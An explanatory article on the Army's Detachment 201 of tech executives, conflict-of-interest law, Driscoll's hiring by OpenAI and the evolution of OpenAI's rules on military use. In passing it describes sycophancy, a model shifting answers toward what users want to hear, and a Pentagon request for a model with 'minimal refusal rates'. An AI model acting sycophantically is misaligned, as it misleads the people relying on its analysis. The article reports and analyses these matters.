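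The group was right that an employer's interest can create a conflict even if the officer owns no shares. But it described the executives as "overseeing the use and deployment of artificial intelligence", which goes well beyond the advisory role the Army had announced. It wrote less than three weeks after the ceremony, when the officers had barely started, and it described only a risk of self-dealing.

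No outcome of the request appears to be public. The Next Web listed it among the criticisms of the unit in June 2026 but mentioned no reply from the Inspector General.

Congress doesn't appear to have taken public action on the unit either, although Military.com wrote in 2025 that lawmakers were increasingly worried about large technology companies' influence on the Army. Senator Warren's July 2026 letter, for example, concerned the Pentagon's AI contracts.

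### Driscoll's move to OpenAI

Daniel Driscoll, the Army secretary who swore in the second cohort in June 2026, now works for OpenAI. He left the Pentagon that September after reported clashes with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. On November 2, OpenAI announced that he would become its senior counselor for national security modernization. He will advise on how AI can strengthen national security and cybersecurity, especially among US allies, and help OpenAI's teams understand what security institutions need. Gwanhoo Lee, who chairs the information technology department at American University's business school, said the company was continuing a trend of hiring significant government officials to strengthen its business with the government.

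At least two restrictions apply to Driscoll. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Defense Industry's Revolving Door* (2022) describes a law that bars former generals, admirals and their civilian equivalents from lobbying the Pentagon, or other executive-branch officials on defense matters, for up to two years. An Army secretary ranks above the service's generals, so Driscoll should face the full two years, until September 2028. He is also barred from representing OpenAI to the government on any specific contract or dispute in which he was personally and substantially involved as secretary, for as long as it lasts.

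Neither restriction stops Driscoll from working for OpenAI, and the ban on representing the company doesn't cover advice he gives to its staff. If he negotiated with OpenAI while in office, section 208 required him to stay out of particular matters affecting the company's finances. The date those talks began is not public.

No public evidence connects Detachment 201's work with OpenAI's decision to hire Driscoll, so his new job does not show wrongdoing by the unit. None of the three officers he swore in came from OpenAI, and Weil had left the company two months before that ceremony.

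## Does military service by AI executives affect how their companies limit military use?

No public evidence shows that Weil's commission changed what OpenAI lets the military do with its models. OpenAI's written rules for the Pentagon are looser on weapons than they were in June 2025, but Google, which has nobody in the detachment, also loosened its rules.

In his June 2025 column for WIRED, Steven Levy worried that an officer might bring the Army's aims back to his company. Conflict-of-interest laws don't prevent this.

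Levy's argument begins with the limits AI companies set on harmful uses of their models. OpenAI's rules at the time prohibited using its models to harm people or develop weapons. The Army, however, wants its officers to help make the force more lethal. Its announcement of the unit said the Army Transformation Initiative aims to make the force "leaner, smarter, and more lethal", and Driscoll told senators that the initiative would eliminate programs that didn't contribute to lethality. An executive who is also an officer has taken on both aims, and Levy asked whom he would be serving when his company next set its policy on military use.

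Weil answered that his service was a personal matter, and that the military has plenty of uses for AI that don't involve killing. It does have such uses, and the detachment's work on recruitment fits that description better than its work on munitions supply chains. But calling his service personal doesn't really answer the objection, because someone who joins the Army as a private individual can still return to the office with different views on military AI.

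Parmeter, the Pentagon official behind the unit, didn't deny that this might happen. He told Levy that the officers' wider perspective would be a plus when they decided the direction of AI at their companies. A March 2026 commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) gives him some support. It argues that AI companies don't understand classified intelligence on threats or military principles such as proportionality, which forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm relative to the military gain. An executive who learned about these things in uniform might write better limits, which could be stricter or looser.

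The same commentary also challenges Levy's assumption that company limits deserve protection. It says citizens shouldn't want a company with no accountability for defending the country to add restrictions beyond those Congress and the courts have chosen. Anyone who accepts this will worry less about dual loyalty than someone who thinks the law lags far behind the technology and so sees company limits as one of the few checks available.

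OpenAI is a better test of this argument than Palantir because OpenAI had a written ban on weapons and a current executive in the unit. Palantir has openly sold software to the military for years, so Sankar had few limits to loosen.

### OpenAI's rules in June 2025 and now

When Weil took the oath, OpenAI's usage policy banned customers from using its services to "develop or use weapons" or to "injure others or destroy property", according to The American Bazaar (2025). OpenAI had dropped a broader ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security* reports that the contract required the Pentagon to follow OpenAI's policies, so the weapons ban formally applied to the military too.

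*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of Pentagon documents obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. They show that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI agreed in 2025 to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

In late February 2026, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon had just had a dispute with Anthropic, which wanted to ban mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract language printed in the same post is narrower. It lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently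 directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

OpenAI also relies on technical limits. Its models run in the cloud, behind safety filters that the company controls, and staff with security clearances monitor the work. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the agreement doesn't allow. Keeping models off weapons is a sensible precaution for drones, but it does less to restrict a model in a data center that helps people choose targets.

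On March 2, OpenAI added wording to its Pentagon contract against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including surveillance with personal data bought from companies. But Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the claim about domestic surveillance "misleading at best". OpenAI had published only parts of the contract, and The Intercept (2026) told readers not to expect proof of what the company said it had secured.

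In July 2026 OpenAI issued a fuller set of principles for national security work. They require "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force, but the company says this "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People must make informed decisions about the conditions of use, such as the type of target, area and duration. The principles call for closer scrutiny of uses related to targeting but don't categorically exclude them or offensive operations.

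OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, still forbid customers from using the company's services to develop, buy or use weapons. But OpenAI can now grant chosen partners exceptions case by case, and it gives national security as an example.

News coverage tends to simplify OpenAI's limits on military use. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that the company has written bans on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance into its Pentagon work. Zier, a former deputy chief of staff to the defense secretary, leads OpenAI's national security strategic initiatives. The article's description matches the red lines OpenAI announced in February, but the July principles, which also cover future contracts, leave room for a system that selects and attacks targets by itself if people have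 authorized it and set its limits.

### Did Weil shape the rules?

No public document or news report connects Weil with any of these changes. The dates don't point to him either.

| Date | OpenAI's rules on military use | Weil's position |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Ban on "military and warfare" uses ends | Not yet at OpenAI |
| June 2025 | Ban on developing or using weapons in force | Chief product officer; joins the Army Reserve |
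| October 2025 | Revised policy requires OpenAI's approval for national security uses | At OpenAI |
| February–March 2026 | Agreement on classified networks, with three red lines | At OpenAI |
| July 2026 | Principles leave room for some targeting and offensive uses | Left in April |
| November 2026 | Usage policies provide for case-by-case exceptions | Left in April |

OpenAI removed its broadest ban before Weil arrived and published its most detailed principles after he left. The October 2025 revision and the February agreement fell within the ten months when he was both an officer and an OpenAI executive, so he could have taken part in them, but the timing doesn't show that he did.

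Other people appear in accounts of this work. Sasha Baker was OpenAI's head of national security policy in April 2026, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026). The Information reports that chief executive Sam Altman, national security partnerships chief Katrina Mulligan and AI safety researcher Boaz Barak tried to calm employees who objected to the February agreement. For the July principles, OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) credits David Kris, an outside national security expert, with helping to run the process, along with listening sessions across the company.

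The Pentagon also had more direct ways to press OpenAI. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document that asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates", one that would seldom turn down a military request. OpenAI says that this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. The government's lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version but retracted this hours later, so it remains unclear whether the signed contract included the wording. Either way, the Pentagon made its request through a contract negotiation and didn't need a reservist to pass it on.

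Google's change of policy further weakens the case for Weil's influence. In February 2025, four months before the detachment existed, Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, according to Computer Weekly's *Silicon Valley execs sworn in to US Army reserves specialist unit*. Something other than Army commissions was clearly pushing the industry toward military work. Weil could still have influenced OpenAI's internal discussions as chief product officer without leaving public evidence, because those discussions are mostly private.

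### Rank without the risk

Elke Schwarz, a professor of political theory at Queen Mary University London, objects to the arrangement regardless of its effect on company policy. She told Computer Weekly that people who enlist know what it means to "risk your life and potentially take the lives of others", and that the military accustoms them to its values. The executives received a senior rank without that experience, and she fears they may misunderstand the moral weight of the work. She also sees "a loosening of the boundaries between civilian and non-civilian".

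Her point about danger is weaker than it looks, since many soldiers work at desks and are unlikely ever to see combat. Her point about values is stronger for the first cohort, which skipped most of the usual training, than for the second. The blurred boundary also causes a practical problem. Schwarz complains that the public has to take the executives' integrity on trust, and OpenAI's rules are an example, because outsiders can't tell what part, if any, Weil played in them. Outsiders would have had less reason to ask if he had stayed a civilian.

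Schwarz also distrusts the word "lethal". She said that the people killed in recent wars have usually been civilians, and that talk of greater lethality can hide a willingness to accept more civilian deaths.

Sophia Goodfriend, an anthropologist who studies AI in Middle Eastern conflicts, is more concerned with whether the weapons work. She told Computer Weekly that many AI systems for surveillance and autonomous weapons are new and largely unproven in battle, so armies need to judge them critically and check that they don't lead to human rights abuses. That is harder when executives of the companies that make them also hold high-level military posts. She also said that even a system that works as designed can do damage, because AI-assisted targeting in Gaza made it easier to keep a war going by letting the army find and bomb targets faster with fewer people.

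The recusal rules and the executives' fairly junior rank partly address this concern. But the rules can't make other officers candid about a colleague's company, and the Pentagon now has less capacity for independent assessment. Quartz's *How Big Tech learned to love America's military* reports that in May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office from 94 to 45. That cut probably affects the testing of AI weapons more than the seven reservists do.

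Goodfriend's later comments support the same conclusion. After the 2025 contracts became public, she told Biddle that company engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. Those engineers are contractors, and their work doesn't depend on Detachment 201.

### Sankar's case for technologists in the room

Sankar thinks the greater danger is that technologists stay away. In his article on the day of the ceremony, he wrote that the people behind America's technical lead are "too often absent from the rooms where national security decisions are made". His October 2024 essay, *The Defense Reformation*, gives the history, which *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) summarizes. At a Pentagon dinner in 1993, William Perry, then deputy defense secretary, warned contractors to expect deep and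 lasting budget cuts. Dozens of companies merged into a few giants, and commercial technology and defense separated in what Sankar calls "the Great Schism".

The CNAS commentary suggests that this could matter for AI because the government lacks the companies' knowledge of how models fail. One such failure is sycophancy, in which a model shifts its answers toward what the user wants to hear. A general who relies on AI for intelligence analysis would benefit from having someone nearby who understands such failures.

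But this is an argument for expertise, which civilians can supply. Technologists were also much better represented by 2026. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that the Army's under secretary, Michael Obadal, came from Anduril and that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, came from the AI company Scale AI. It also found that nine AI companies with Pentagon ties had raised their spending on defense lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Sankar may well be right that the Pentagon buys too slowly, but he isn't neutral, because Palantir stands to profit from the faster buying and less regulation his essay calls for.

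### "Ten years ago"

"Ten years ago this probably would have gotten me canceled," Weil told Levy in June 2025, calling the change "a much better state of the world". Levy agreed that Weil would probably have been canceled then. Around 2016, when Weil was at Instagram, its parent company Facebook was falling out with Oculus founder Palmer Luckey, a Trump supporter who loved military hardware. Someone once called the police because Luckey had brought a Humvee with toy machine guns onto the Facebook campus. Luckey later co-founded Anduril, which is now Meta's military partner.

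The best-known revolt was at Google. Almost 5,000 of its workers signed petitions against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and dozens resigned, according to Quartz. Google let the contract lapse and adopted principles restricting military work, including the pledge it dropped in 2025.

Schwarz thinks the war in Ukraine changed minds by letting people present investment in defense companies as a moral duty. Quartz puts more weight on money, arguing that consumer revenue can't cover the cost of building large AI models. That doesn't explain OpenAI's $200 million Pentagon contract very well, since the company's annualized revenue was already $10 billion.

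Goodfriend said in 2025 that the commissions might have set off large protests six years earlier, but that the industry now largely accepted them. There are no public reports of OpenAI employees protesting against Weil's commission. But in response to the February 2026 agreement, Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned on "principle", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026), and a surge of users deleted the ChatGPT app.

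Some of the unease lasted. Sarah Yager, who became OpenAI's first human rights and responsible deployment lead in June 2026, had suspected that the job was a branding exercise. In *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead*, Forlini (2026) reports that Yager decided to take it after talking to employees, particularly younger ones "who are very worried about what they are creating and who's at the wheel". Yager has since brought in outside experts to test how the models respond in high-stakes situations, and engineers have adjusted the models based on those tests.
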